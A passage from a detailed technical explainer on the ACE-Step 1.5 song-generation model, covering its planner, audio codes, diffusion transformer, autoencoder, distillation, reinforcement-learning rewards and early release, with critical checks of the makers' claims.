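Three networks then work in turn. The planner, a language model, writes a plan that ends in a string of audio codes, symbols that each stand for a fifth of a second of music. The DiT uses the plan, the caption and the lyrics to produce the song's latent. Finally, the autoencoder's decoder turns the latent into stereo sound. The song has a different length in each form:

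| Form of the song | One second | Four minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Stereo sound | 48,000 samples in each of two channels | 23 million samples |
| Latent | 25 frames of 64 numbers | 6,000 frames |
| Positions in the DiT | 12.5 | 3,000 |
| Audio codes | 5 | 1,200 |

Gong added a planner because a text prompt leaves too much of the sound unspecified. Many different recordings fit the words "piano ballad", so a diffusion model that starts from text alone has to work out the composition and the sound at the same time. In ACE-Step 1.5, the planner decides most of the composition and the DiT decides most of the sound.

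### The plan

The planner comes in three sizes, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Gong and colleagues built each from the Qwen3 text model of the same size. Like a chatbot, the planner produces one token at a time. It starts with the song's basic data in YAML, a plain text format with a name and a value on each line. For the ballad, these lines might look like this (the values are made up):

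```
bpm: 75
keyscale: A minor
timesignature: 4
duration: 240
vocal_language: zh
```

The planner writes the data first because every token depends on the ones before it. Once it has written a tempo of 75 beats per minute, audio codes that suit this tempo become more likely. Gong and colleagues call this chain-of-thought reasoning, the usual term for a language model writing intermediate steps before its answer. By default, the program blocks any token that would break the format.

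Users can set these values themselves, such as a tempo between 30 and 300 beats per minute. The values guide the music but do not determine it exactly. According to Gong, a request for 120 beats per minute may produce a song at 118 or 122.

The planner can also expand the caption. If the user enters only a short description, it writes the lyrics as well. In the ballad, the user's lyrics set out the structure with tags such as "[Chorus - powerful]" and "[Bridge - whispered]". Gong advises against putting several instructions into one tag because the model may sing them. He also recommends six to ten syllables per line because the model fits syllables to beats.

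The planner then writes the 1,200 audio codes. For each one, it scores every possible symbol, and the program turns the scores into probabilities and draws a symbol. By default, the program draws only from the most likely symbols, which together make up 90% of the probability. The default settings also apply classifier-free guidance to the scores, with a strength of 2 and "NO USER INPUT" as the prompt for the run without the user's request.

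### What an audio code contains

At 75 beats per minute, a beat lasts 0.8 seconds and takes four codes. The ballad therefore has one code for every sixteenth note.

There are 64,000 different codes, which the planner treats as additional words. The planner's vocabulary has 217,204 entries, according to the code and settings released with the model in *Upload folder using huggingface_hub*. That is 65,535 more than the vocabulary of the Qwen3 text encoder that comes with the model, enough to fit all the codes.

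A small network called the tokenizer defines what the codes mean. It combines five frames of a latent, or 320 numbers, into a single array of 2,048 numbers. Finite scalar quantization (FSQ), which Fabian Mentzer and colleagues introduced in 2023, then reduces the array to six numbers and rounds each to one of a few fixed levels. Three of the numbers have eight levels and the other three have five, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 64,000 combinations.

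For a number $z$ with five levels, the rounding is

$$q = \text{round}(2\tanh z)$$

Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so $q$ can only be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. If $z$ is 0.7, for example, $2\tanh z$ is 1.21 and $q$ is 1. The numbers with eight levels work the same way, except that the grid is shifted by half a step.

The program then combines the six levels into one code. Counting each level from zero, the levels 3, 7, 0, 2, 4 and 1 give

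$$3 + 8\cdot 7 + 64\cdot 0 + 512\cdot 2 + 2560\cdot 4 + 12800\cdot 1 = 24{,}123$$

Older methods learn a list of typical arrays during training and replace each new array with the nearest entry, but many entries can end up unused. FSQ uses a fixed grid instead of a learned list, which mostly avoids this problem.

A choice among 64,000 symbols carries about 16 bits of information, so the codes for the whole ballad come to some 19,200 bits, or 2.4 kilobytes, about as much as a page of plain text. An uncompressed recording of the same length, at 16 bits per sample, takes up 46 megabytes. The codes can therefore hold only an outline of the music, and the DiT has to supply the rest. Gong says the codes contain the melody, the orchestration and some information about timbre, the characteristic sound of a voice or instrument.

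The planner writes a twentieth as many symbols as YuE's first language model, so it has far fewer chances to make a mistake that affects everything after it. The DiT can also probably compensate for small errors, because it generates the sound afresh and doesn't have to reproduce every code exactly.

### The planner's four modes

Gong and colleagues trained the planner to work in four modes, including planner, co-pilot and refiner. In planner mode, it turns a request into a plan and audio codes, as with the ballad. In co-pilot mode, which the program calls "Simple Mode", it expands a simple idea into a full song description with lyrics. In refiner mode, it puts the user's own caption and lyrics into a standard form that suits the DiT.

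Listener mode works in the opposite direction. The tokenizer turns a recording into audio codes, and the planner writes a caption and lyrics to match. Gong says the captions are imprecise but roughly right. That is to be expected, because the planner receives only 16 bits for each fifth of a second, so many different instruments and voices must share the same codes.

All three sizes of the planner learned from the same data. According to Gong, the larger ones have more world knowledge, handle rare styles and instruments better, and are better at retaining a melody from a reference recording. In their documentation, Gong and colleagues rate the smallest planner as weak at copying a melody, the middle one as medium and the largest as strong. They rate the two smaller planners as medium at both composition and understanding audio, and the largest as strong at both. These ratings are the makers'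 own, and the documentation gives no measurements to support them.

Users can also switch the planner off. In an example from the documentation of DiffSynth-Studio, a toolkit for running and training generative models, the program loads only the DiT, the text encoder and the autoencoder. The user supplies the caption, the lyrics, the length (160 seconds), the tempo (100 beats per minute) and the key (B minor). The DiT receives no audio codes, so it has to generate the melody itself.

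This can help with unusual requests. Gong says the planner handles unfamiliar captions less well than the DiT does, such as one that asks for classical strings and hardcore metal at the same time. He suggests describing a sequence instead, with soft strings at the start and metal in the middle.

It is hard to tell how much the planner improves an ordinary song, because Gong and colleagues used the 1.7-billion-parameter planner when they compared ACE-Step 1.5 with other models and reported no results for the DiT alone. A listening test with the planner on and off would have shown whether the central idea of the design works as well as they say.

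### How the DiT uses the plan

Before the DiT can use the audio codes, another small network, the detokenizer, turns them back into a rough latent. It makes five copies of each code's array and adds a different learned array to each copy, so the five frames can differ. Two transformer layers then process the copies. The result, which Gong and colleagues call the source latent, has the same shape as the finished latent. For the ballad, that is 6,000 frames of 64 numbers.

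At each denoising step, the DiT receives three arrays side by side:

$$X = [\,S \;|\; M \;|\; x\,]$$

$S$ is the source latent, $M$ is a mask that marks the frames to generate, and $x$ is the noisy latent that will become the song. Each has 64 numbers per frame, so $X$, which combines all three, has 192. For a new song, the mask marks every frame. $S$ and $M$ stay the same while the noise in $x$ gradually falls.

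The DiT first joins neighbouring frames in pairs, which halves the sequence from 6,000 frames to 3,000 positions. The sequence then passes through 24 transformer layers of two alternating kinds. In odd-numbered layers, each position exchanges information only with positions up to 128 places away, which is about ten seconds, or three bars of the ballad, in either direction. In even-numbered layers, every position exchanges information with every other, so the last chorus can match the first. Gong and colleagues say the local layers capture details such as the attack of a note, and the global ones keep rhythm and melody consistent.

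The local layers reduce computation. A global layer compares all 3,000 positions with one another, which takes 9 million attention weights, while a local layer takes only about 750,000. Each layer computes 16 sets of attention weights in parallel, each from different queries. Every two sets of queries share one set of keys and values, a method called grouped-query attention, which saves memory and computation.

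Unlike the first ACE-Step, the global layers do not use linear attention, so their computation quadruples when a song's length doubles. The paper does not explain the change. Joining frames in pairs keeps the computation manageable. Without it, each global layer would need 36 million weights for the ballad. A ten-minute song, the longest the model officially supports, has 7,500 positions with pairing and needs 56 million weights per layer. Gong warns that very long songs may still repeat themselves or lose their structure.

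### Caption, lyrics and timbre

The audio codes give the DiT a rough plan of what should happen at each moment. The DiT receives the caption and lyrics separately, each through its own encoder. A ready-made text encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, turns each token of the caption into 1,024 numbers. The lyrics go through an eight-layer encoder that the team trained for the song model.

A user can also add a reference recording whose sound the new song should imitate. The program joins ten-second excerpts from the recording's beginning, middle and end into a 30-second clip. The autoencoder turns the clip into 750 frames, and a four-layer timbre encoder reduces these to a single array of 2,048 numbers. Because one array represents the whole clip, it can describe features that stay much the same throughout, such as the singer's voice, the instruments and the mix, but it can capture little of the melody,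 which changes over time.

The program joins the encoded lyrics, timbre and caption into one sequence. The DiT draws on this sequence through cross-attention. Each position in the music supplies a query $q_i$, and each item in the sequence supplies a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The weight of item $j$ at position $i$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{128}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{128}}}$$

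and the output is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$. The number 128 is the length of each query and key. If there were only two items and their exponents were 2 and 0, their weights would be 0.88 and 0.12.

This is how the model times each word. The user gives no start times, so the DiT has to learn to put most of the weight on "moonlight" at the positions where the singer should sing it. Training the first ACE-Step to match words and music required two existing audio networks. The paper on version 1.5 does not mention these networks.

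The caption, lyrics and codes all influence the result, so they should agree. Gong gives the example of a caption describing a violin solo in intimate chamber music, paired with lyrics that contain a tag for a distorted electric guitar solo. The model does not handle such contradictions well, and the quality of the song falls.

The released DiT file is 4.8 GB at two bytes per parameter, so it holds about 2.4 billion parameters, more than the stated 2 billion. The file also includes the lyric and timbre encoders, the tokenizer and the detokenizer.

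### From the latent to stereo sound

The latent is complete after the last denoising step, which is the eighth in the turbo version and usually the fiftieth in the others. The autoencoder's decoder then turns the latent's 6,000 frames into 11.5 million audio samples for each of the two channels.

The encoder, which the program uses whenever a user supplies a recording, works in the opposite direction. It shortens the sequence in five stages, by factors of 2, 4, 4, 6 and 10. One second of sound goes from 48,000 time points to 24,000, then 6,000, 1,500, 250 and finally 25. Together, the five stages give the advertised 1,920-fold compression.

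Unlike the first ACE-Step's autoencoder, the new one works directly on the waveform, so it needs no vocoder to estimate the phase. It can also reproduce frequencies up to 24,000 hertz, beyond the range of human hearing. Gong and colleagues adapted its configuration from SongBloom.

They trained the autoencoder for 600,000 steps on 120 A100s. Training for accuracy alone tends to produce dull sound, because a network that cannot tell exactly how a cymbal should sound settles on an average. The team therefore used adversarial training, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell rebuilt recordings from real ones. The autoencoder learns to fool it. In outline, the training program minimises

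$$L = L_{\text{rebuild}} + \lambda L_{\text{adv}} + \beta L_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term measures the difference between the original and the rebuilt recording. The second is large when the discriminator classifies the rebuilt recording as fake. The third, the KL divergence, measures how much the distribution of the latents differs from a standard random distribution.

The adversarial weight $\lambda$ was 0.1 for the first 500,000 steps. For the last 100,000, the team raised it to 0.5 and removed the KL term, which makes latents easier for a DiT to generate but limits how much detail they can carry. Removing it only at the end presumably preserved most of the latents' earlier structure while letting them carry more detail. The team reports that this made the sound considerably sharper.

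The autoencoder is small compared with the other networks. In *ACE Step 1.5 GGUF*, a conversion of the model for other software, it takes up 322 MB, or about 160 million parameters at two bytes each. The conversion offers the DiT in several compressed sizes but keeps the autoencoder at full size because the sound quality depends on it.

Gong and colleagues say the new autoencoder reconstructs recordings better than the type used in the first version, especially in the clarity of vocals and the separation of instruments. They give no figures, although they could easily have repeated their 2025 comparison with DiffRhythm's autoencoder. The claim is still plausible because the new design eliminates the vocoder and the loss of phase, two known causes of poor sound.

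### Six tasks for one model

The source latent and the mask let the same DiT do six tasks. The table, based on the paper and documentation by Gong and colleagues, shows what the program puts into the source latent for each task and which released variants of the model support it.

| Task | Source latent | Result | Base | SFT | Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to music | Silence, or the planner's codes | A new song | Yes | Yes | Yes |
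| Cover | A song reduced to audio codes | The same composition in a new style | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repaint | A song with one passage silenced | A new version of that passage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extract | A full mix | One track, such as the drums | Yes | No | No |
| Add a layer | One or more existing tracks | A new part that fits them | Yes | No | No |
| Complete | A single track, such as a voice | A full accompaniment | Yes | No | No |

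Text-to-music generation starts from silence because silence contains no composition to follow. In the first training phase, the source latent was always silence. In the second, the team varied the source and the mask so that the model would learn to use them.

With the planner switched on, generating a song from text works almost the same way as making a cover. In both cases, the DiT receives a song as audio codes and renders it according to the caption and lyrics. The codes come from an existing recording for a cover and from the planner for a new song. Users can save a song's codes and render them again with different random noise, which gives another performance of much the same composition.

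Suppose the user likes the finished ballad but wants to hear it as synth-pop, and also wants to change one line in the bridge. These would be two separate requests, with the following inputs:

| Input | Cover | Repaint |
|---|---|---|
| `task_type` | cover | repaint |
| `src_audio` | The finished ballad | The finished ballad |
| `caption` | 80s synth-pop, male vocal, bright synths, punchy drums | The original caption |
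| `lyrics` | The original lyrics | The original lyrics with one new line |
| `audio_cover_strength` | 0.5 | Not needed |
| `repainting_start` | Not needed | 150 seconds |
| `repainting_end` | Not needed | 166 seconds |

For the cover, the autoencoder turns the ballad into 6,000 frames, and the tokenizer reduces these to 1,200 codes. This reduction discards the piano's exact sound and much of the singer's voice, which makes a change of style possible. The detokenizer turns the codes into a source latent, the mask marks the whole song, and the DiT starts from pure noise with the new caption. According to DiffSynth-Studio's documentation, the cover strength sets the share of denoising steps that use the source. At 0.5, the turbo version uses the source in four of its eight steps. A higher value keeps the result closer to the original composition.

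For the repaint, the program skips the codes and uses the full latent, because the new passage has to match the sound of the rest. At 25 frames a second, the chosen 16 seconds are frames 3,750 to 4,150. The program replaces these 400 frames with silence in the source latent and marks them in the mask. The other 5,600 frames give the DiT the music before and after the passage, including the singer's voice and the mix. The local layers connect the new passage with roughly ten seconds on either side, and the global layers with the whole song.

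A repainted passage can last from 3 to 90 seconds. Users can also extend a song by repainting beyond its end, and can in principle repeat this to reach any length. Repainting can also fill the gap between two recordings. Unnatural transitions were a known fault of the first ACE-Step. The paper on version 1.5 calls repainting "seamless", but its tests cover only the generation of new songs.

The remaining three tasks involve single tracks. The text has to name the track, because the source latent and the mask don't indicate whether the user wants the drums or the bass. Even when it extracts a track, the DiT generates it from noise, using the full mix as a guide. An extracted drum track is therefore a reconstruction and may differ in small ways from what the drummer played. Such differences could matter to an engineer restoring an old recording, though they matter little to someone who wants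 a practice track. The paper gives no measurements of how closely extracted tracks match the originals.

Only the base form can do these three tasks, and this is also true of the larger XL versions released in April 2026. The documentation gives this limit in its table of models but not in its list of features, which includes track separation and automatic accompaniment for vocals. The standard download contains the turbo form and the middle-sized planner, so anyone who wants to split a song into tracks has to download the base form as well. The makers rate the base form's sound quality as medium, compared with high for SFT and very high for turbo. A user might therefore generate the ballad with turbo, then switch to base to extract the piano.

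## How it was made fast and trained to follow instructions

The turbo form of ACE-Step 1.5 makes a song in eight denoising steps. The base and SFT forms normally take fifty, and they run the network twice at each step because they use classifier-free guidance. Gong and colleagues produced the turbo form by distillation, which trains a fast student model to match the results of a slow teacher model. They also designed reinforcement learning for the DiT and the planner to make them follow requests more closely.

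### Training the eight-step model

The student has to be trained to take long steps that still end in the right place, because cutting the teacher's steps from fifty to eight would harm the sound. The ideal path to the finished latent curves, and longer steps land further from it.

The training method builds on DMD2, a version of distribution matching distillation (DMD) that Tianwei Yin and colleagues published in 2024 for image models. Training pushes the student's songs, as a group, towards the range of songs that the teacher would make, without requiring the student to copy any particular one.

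The student generates a latent, and the program adds fresh noise to it. Two networks, the teacher and a surrogate, then estimate the clean latent. The surrogate trains continually on the student's output, so its estimates resemble the student's songs. If the student's cymbals are too dull, for example, the surrogate's estimate will have dull cymbals and the teacher's will have brighter ones. The difference between the two estimates gives the direction in which the student should change.

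The teacher's estimate normally includes guidance. Dongyang Liu and colleagues pointed out in 2025, in their work on a "decoupled" form of the method, that the correction then has two parts:

$$\Delta = (\hat{x}_{\text{with}} - \hat{x}_{\text{surrogate}}) + (s-1)(\hat{x}_{\text{with}} - \hat{x}_{\text{without}})$$

Here $\hat{x}_{\text{with}}$ and $\hat{x}_{\text{without}}$ are the teacher's estimates with and without the prompt, and $s$ is the guidance strength. Suppose that for one number in the latent, the teacher estimates 0.5 with the prompt and 0.4 without it, the surrogate estimates 0.6, and $s$ is 4. The first part is −0.1 and the second is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, so training pushes the number up by an amount proportional to 0.2. Liu and colleagues found that the second part, guidance, contributes most to turning a slow model into a fast one. The first part mainly keeps training stable and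 prevents artefacts.

The student thus learns to produce guided results in a single run per step. *Add ACE-Step pipeline for text-to-music generation*, the notes on adding the model to diffusers, a widely used library for diffusion models, describes turbo as "guidance-distilled". The diffusers code resets any guidance setting above 1 to 1 and warns the user. The drawback is that turbo users can no longer choose how strongly the prompt counts.

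Gong and colleagues added a discriminator, as they had for the autoencoder, but this one takes latents as input instead of sound. This requires far less computation, because latents are much smaller and the decoder does not need to run. The discriminator uses ConvNeXt, a design originally developed for recognising images.

### The time-step shift

With so few steps, it matters at which noise levels the program takes them. A setting called the shift controls this. The diffusers developers found that they could reproduce turbo's schedules exactly by starting with evenly spaced noise levels and applying the standard shift formula for flow matching:

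$$\sigma' = \frac{k\,\sigma}{1+(k-1)\,\sigma}$$

$\sigma$ is the evenly spaced noise level and $k$ is the shift. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and a shift of 3, the new level is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. The full schedules are as follows:

| Noise at the start of step | Shift 1 | Shift 2 | Shift 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.933 | 0.955 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.857 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.769 | 0.833 |
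| 5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 6 | 0.375 | 0.545 | 0.643 |
| 7 | 0.250 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.222 | 0.300 |

At shift 1, the program takes four steps to bring the noise down to 0.5. At shift 3 it takes six, leaving only two to remove the rest. The early, noisy steps determine the outline of a song, and the late ones its fine detail. Gong compares a high shift to drawing the outline first and filling in the details afterwards. He says a low shift gives more detail, but some of that detail may be noise.

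During distillation, the program picked a shift of 1, 2 or 3 at random. Gong and colleagues say that a fixed shift exposes the networks to too little variety and leads to overfitting. A single schedule in the table contains eight noise levels, while the three together contain twenty different ones.

Gong and colleagues also released turbo models distilled in other ways. According to Gong, the one trained only at shift 1 has richer detail but follows the meaning of the prompt less well. The one trained only at shift 3 is clearer and richer in timbre, but it can sound "dry" and uses few instruments. An experimental version accepts any shift from 1 to 5. Gong recommends the standard turbo model as the best balanced and most thoroughly tested. These are one developer's impressions, but they fit the schedules, since a model that uses six steps for the outline has few left for detail.

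People who run the model from their own programs can get unsuitable settings by default. Gong and colleagues report their eight-step result for a shift of 3, and *ACE-Step v1.5 XL Turbo Diffusers*, the model card for a later and larger version, also recommends 3. But ACE-Step's documentation for its Python interface gives a default shift of 1. The interface also defaults to eight steps for every form of the model, as the diffusers developers discovered when their results did not match the original's. Someone who loads the base form, which was never distilled, and keeps the defaults therefore runs it for eight steps, although Gong recommends 32 to 100.

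### Whether the student beats its teacher

Gong and colleagues say that the student outperforms its teacher, partly because a discriminator compares the student's latents with those of real recordings. If the teacher always makes cymbals a little dull, a student that only copied it would too, but the discriminator can learn to recognise dull cymbals as fake.

The other reason is that the student avoids discretization errors, the small errors that come from following a curved path in straight steps. Taking fewer steps normally makes these errors larger, but the student doesn't have to follow the teacher's path. Training evaluates its finished output, so it can learn steps that reach the right endpoint by a different route. Gong adds that errors accumulate over the teacher's fifty steps.

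Both explanations are plausible, but Gong and colleagues publish no test of turbo against the SFT form, only a higher quality rating for turbo in their documentation. Gong is more balanced in his own guide, where he says that SFT may be slightly less clear than turbo but is better at expressing detail and interpreting the prompt.

Distillation can also make a model's output less varied, because a student can do well in training by producing only a few kinds of song. The makers rate diversity as high for the base model and medium for both SFT and turbo. If these ratings are right, most of the loss came from the fine-tuning before distillation. The makers also rate turbo as harder to fine-tune than the other two.

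### Two speed claims without a baseline

Gong and colleagues claim a speed-up of "over 100×" in their introduction and of 200 times in their section on distillation. They do not say what they are comparing turbo with. Counting how often the DiT has to run gives much smaller numbers:

| Setting | Steps | Runs per step | Total runs | Compared with turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base or SFT with guidance | 50 | 2 | 100 | 12.5 times |
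| SFT without guidance | 50 | 1 | 50 | 6.25 times |
| Turbo | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

Some users do run SFT without guidance. *Architecture*, the documentation for a C++ rewrite of the program called acestep.cpp, uses that setting in its SFT examples. Gong and colleagues also mention that turbo can work with as few as four steps, which would make it 25 times as fast as the guided teacher, still only an eighth of the speedup in the larger claim.

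A program can process the guided and unguided runs together, as diffusers does, but the graphics card still does nearly all the computation for both. The speedup for a complete song is less than 12.5 times because distillation does not speed up the planner or the autoencoder. If the DiT took 10 seconds and the decoder half a second, distillation would cut the DiT's time to 0.8 seconds and the total from 10.5 seconds to 1.3, which is about eight times as fast.

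The number 200 may come from a comparison with playback speed. Gong and colleagues give it alongside the claim that turbo generates a 240-second song in about one second on an A100, which is about 240 times playback speed. If turbo were 200 times as fast as its teacher, the teacher would need about 200 seconds for the same song. The makers' documentation gives generation times of 0.5 to 10 seconds on an A100, depending on the number of steps and whether the planner is on.

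The one-second figure also almost certainly leaves out the planner, which generates 1,200 audio codes for a song of that length, one after another. For each code, the graphics card has to read all of the planner's parameters from memory. The standard planner has 1.7 billion parameters, which take up about 3.4 GB. An A100 can read at most about 2,000 GB a second, so 1,200 codes take at least two seconds.

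The ACE-Step 1.5 paper claims "sub-second generation" on consumer graphics cards, but its abstract gives a time of under ten seconds for an RTX 3090. The claim is exaggerated, but the gain is still large. On an A100, the first ACE-Step needed about nine seconds to generate a four-minute song, even at its faster setting.

This speed is useful partly because results vary so much between attempts. Turbo can make about twelve songs in the time the guided teacher needs for one. If 60% of attempts get all the words right, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts does so is over 99.9%. The user still has to find the good one, and Gong recommends letting the program score the songs first. His favourite scoring measure is one the team also designed as a reward for reinforcement learning.

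### Scoring the singing by the network's attention

The DiT uses cross-attention to match each position in a song to the word sung there. Gong and colleagues suspected that bad singing goes together with attention that is spread across words instead of focused on one. They based the Attention Alignment Score (AAS) on this idea, and it needs no speech recogniser or human judge.

The table below shows made-up attention weights for three words over five positions in the music.

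| Word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moon | **0.9** | **0.6** | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| light | 0.1 | 0.3 | **0.8** | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| falls | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.8** | **0.9** |

Each column shows which word the network uses at that position, and each row shows when it uses a word. The AAS measures how well these two views agree. It uses dynamic time warping, an old method from speech recognition that matches two sequences running at different speeds. Here it finds the path from the first word to the last, in bold, that collects the most attention without going back.

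The score combines three properties:

- **Coverage** is the share of words that have a clear peak somewhere. All three do here, so coverage is 1. If the singer skipped "light", its row would have no peak and coverage would fall to two thirds.
- **Monotonicity** checks that the words come in the right order. The average positions of the three words are 1.5, 2.9 and 4.3, which is correct. If "falls" came before "light", the score would drop.
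- **Path confidence** is the average weight along the path. In this case it is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 5 = 0.8. Blurred attention would lower it.

Gong and colleagues do not give the threshold for a peak or the formula that combines the three values. They report that the AAS has a correlation of over 95% with human judgements of how well the lyrics and audio match in time. This figure is hard to interpret because they don't say how many songs or listeners they used, or whether they compared individual songs or averages over many songs, which usually correlate much better.

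The AAS also measures only the network's attention, not the sound. If the DiT attends to the character 擎 at the right moment but produces the wrong syllable, the score can still be perfect. The AAS is better suited to catching skipped, repeated and misplaced words than bad pronunciation, but it is still useful for choosing the best of eight songs.

Training on the score carries more risk, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever raises the score, and a network could learn to produce sharper attention without singing more clearly. Comparing a separate speech recogniser's transcripts of songs generated before and after the training could reveal this. Gong and colleagues say that optimising the AAS reduces hallucinations, but they publish no such comparison.

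To train the DiT with this reward, the team used DiffusionNFT, which Kaiwen Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025. Methods such as GRPO need the probability of each output, which is easy to compute for a language model and hard for a diffusion model. DiffusionNFT avoids the problem by treating finished songs as new training examples. The program generates songs, gives each a reward $r$ between 0 and 1, adds noise to them and trains the network to denoise them, as in ordinary flow matching. For a single example, the training moves the network's output towards

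$$v_{\text{new}} = v_{\text{old}} + \frac{2r-1}{\beta}\,(v - v_{\text{old}})$$

where $v$ is the direction from the song to the noise and $\beta$ is a setting that controls the strength. Suppose $v_{\text{old}}$ is 0.8, $v$ is 1.0 and $\beta$ is 1. A song with a reward of 0.9 pulls the output up to 0.96, closer to the direction that leads to this song. A song with a reward of 0.2 pushes it down to 0.68. A reward of exactly 0.5 changes nothing.

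### The planner as composer and listener

Gong and colleagues used the planner's listener mode, which turns audio codes back into a caption, to score the codes the planner writes for a request. The score measures how well the request can be recognised from the codes.

The obvious measure is the probability of the caption $y$ given the codes $c$. But some captions are likely for almost any song, and this measure would favour them. The team therefore used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which subtracts how likely the caption is in general:

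$$\text{PMI}(y, c) = \log p(y \mid c) - \log p(y)$$

Here is an example with invented probabilities:

| Caption | Probability in general | Probability given the codes | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pop song with vocals | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 | log 2 = 0.7 |
| A slow waltz with harpsichord and a whispering singer | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | log 100 = 4.6 |

Given the codes, the generic caption is 200 times as probable as the specific one. But the codes make the specific caption a hundred times as likely as it was before, and the generic caption only twice as likely, so the specific caption has the higher PMI.

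The team trained the planner with GRPO, the method they had already used for the captioner. GRPO only compares outputs within a group, so $\log p(y)$ cancels out if every string of codes in the group belongs to the same caption. For example, if two strings have $\log p(y \mid c)$ of −9 and −11, and $\log p(y)$ is −14, their PMI values are 5 and 3, but the difference is 2 with or without the subtraction. PMI gives a different result only if the captions within a group differ, which can happen because the planner by default rewrites the user's caption before it writes the codes. Subtracting $\log p(y)$ then discourages the planner from turning a detailed request into a bland one that fits nearly everything.

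PMI has a known tendency to favour rare things. A planner could earn a high reward by adding an unusual instrument that is easy to recognise in the codes, whether or not the user wanted it. Limiting how far the rewritten caption may depart from the original would help, but Gong and colleagues do not mention such a limit.

The final reward is a weighted sum of scores for style and atmosphere (50%), lyrics (30%) and data such as tempo and key (20%). Gong and colleagues call the sum "dynamic" but do not explain when or how the weights change.

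### What the public download contains

Gong and colleagues' documentation lists reinforcement learning for all three planners but for none of the six DiT versions, including the XL versions of April 2026. An earlier model card, ACE-Step's *Ace Step1.5*, lists a turbo model with reinforcement learning, `acestep-v15-turbo-rl`, as still to be released. By June 2026, the project's documentation no longer mentioned it.

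In the public download, therefore, the abstract's claim that reinforcement learning aligns the model with the user's request applies only to the planner. Users who switch the planner off, or who make a cover or a repaint, use no part of the model that had this training. The AAS was released as a scoring tool, so home users can use it to choose songs, even though the DiT they run was not trained with it.

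Gong and colleagues also used a version marked "no RL" when they compared ACE-Step 1.5 with other models. The label is next to the DiT, so it is unclear whether the planner had reinforcement learning. The results don't measure how much the AAS would improve the singing. This matters because ACE-Step 1.5 was clearly behind Suno v5 in the same comparison on lyrics, which this reward should improve. There is also no published test of the planner before and after its training.

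### Bias in a model that judges itself

Gong and colleagues say that their rewards eliminate "the biases inherent in external reward models or human preferences". Avoiding such reward models makes sense because one trained on people's ratings learns the raters' taste, and a song model trained to score well on it may drift towards whatever most of them like. Gong thinks that a model trained to please everyone ends up producing the average of popular music, which he calls extremely mediocre. A reward based on whether the codes match the request doesn't directly favour pop over free jazz.

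However, the planner learned what captions mean from the same labels as the rest of the model. Suppose the captioner often labelled mandolins as guitars. The planner would then learn to write mandolin-like codes for some guitar requests, and when scoring its own output, it would also classify those codes as a guitar. They would get a high reward, and training would make the mistake more common. A separate scoring model trained on different data might have caught it. The planner's scores are also coarse, because they are based only on the audio codes.

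If the listener keeps changing along with the composer during training, the two could also develop codes that the listener labels "violin" but the DiT does not turn into a violin sound. Using a fixed copy of the planner as the listener would largely prevent this, but Gong and colleagues do not say whether they did so.

The reward also reflects human preferences, because people decided that style should count for half of it and tempo and key for a fifth, and that sharp attention means good singing. The claim is therefore too strong. The method removes the tastes of an outside judge, which is an advantage for unusual music, but it keeps the errors in the model's training data and can reinforce them.

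## January and February 2026: the release, home computers and AMD's support

ACE-Step 1.5 reached the public in stages in January and February 2026. Gong and colleagues published their technical report at the start of February. On 4 February, the chipmaker AMD (2026) announced "day zero support", meaning its customers could run the model from the day it came out. On 12 February, Skelton (2026) wrote in *Generate AI Music with ACE-Step 1.5* that the model had appeared the week before.

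Both accounts point to a public launch in early February, when ComfyUI could run the model. AMD presumably counted its "day zero" from that launch, not from the first files in January.

Xuerui Yang, one of the report's seven authors, worked at StepFun, while everyone who wrote the 2025 paper worked at ACE Studio. In their early documentation, the makers warned of fake ACE-Step websites and asked people not to pay for anything on them.

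Gong and colleagues proposed a 17-point checklist for judging music models by more than their sound. The first three points concern access. A model should run on a home computer, work on common graphics cards (such as those with less than 8 GB of VRAM) and install as a finished package. How well ACE-Step 1.5 met these points at its release depended a lot on the user's graphics card.

### Two ways to run it

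The makers' own program opens in a web browser and downloads the models the first time it runs. It offers all the functions, including covers and repainting. For Windows users with Nvidia cards, the makers also prepared a package with everything already installed.

Many people instead used ComfyUI, which had already supported the first ACE-Step. In ComfyUI, a user builds a process by connecting boxes called nodes. One node loads the model, another encodes the text, a third runs the denoising steps, and others decode and save the result. The user can replace one node without changing the others, and save the arrangement as a file for others to open. AMD's *ComfyUI image generation on ROCm* describes it as a way to build complex processes without writing code. Beginners can start from a template, a ready-made arrangement that needs only a caption and lyrics.

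At launch, the ComfyUI version could generate new songs and use LoRA add-ons. ComfyUI listed covers and repainting as "coming soon", so users could not yet use it to turn an existing ballad into synth-pop.

ComfyUI's developers advised starting with songs of 90 to 120 seconds, although the model officially supports songs of up to ten minutes. They also suggested making 8 or 16 songs at once and keeping the best, because "the model can be inconsistent". ACE-Step's makers list ComfyUI as a partner, so this criticism is more telling than it would be from a rival. Memory and speed also matter more to users who follow the advice, because they generate 8 or 16 songs to keep one.

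### Whether the model fits in 4 GB

Gong and colleagues say that the model runs with "less than 4GB of VRAM", but it needs two memory-saving methods to run on a 4 GB card. According to their documentation, the weights of the 2-billion-parameter DiT alone take about 4.7 GB.

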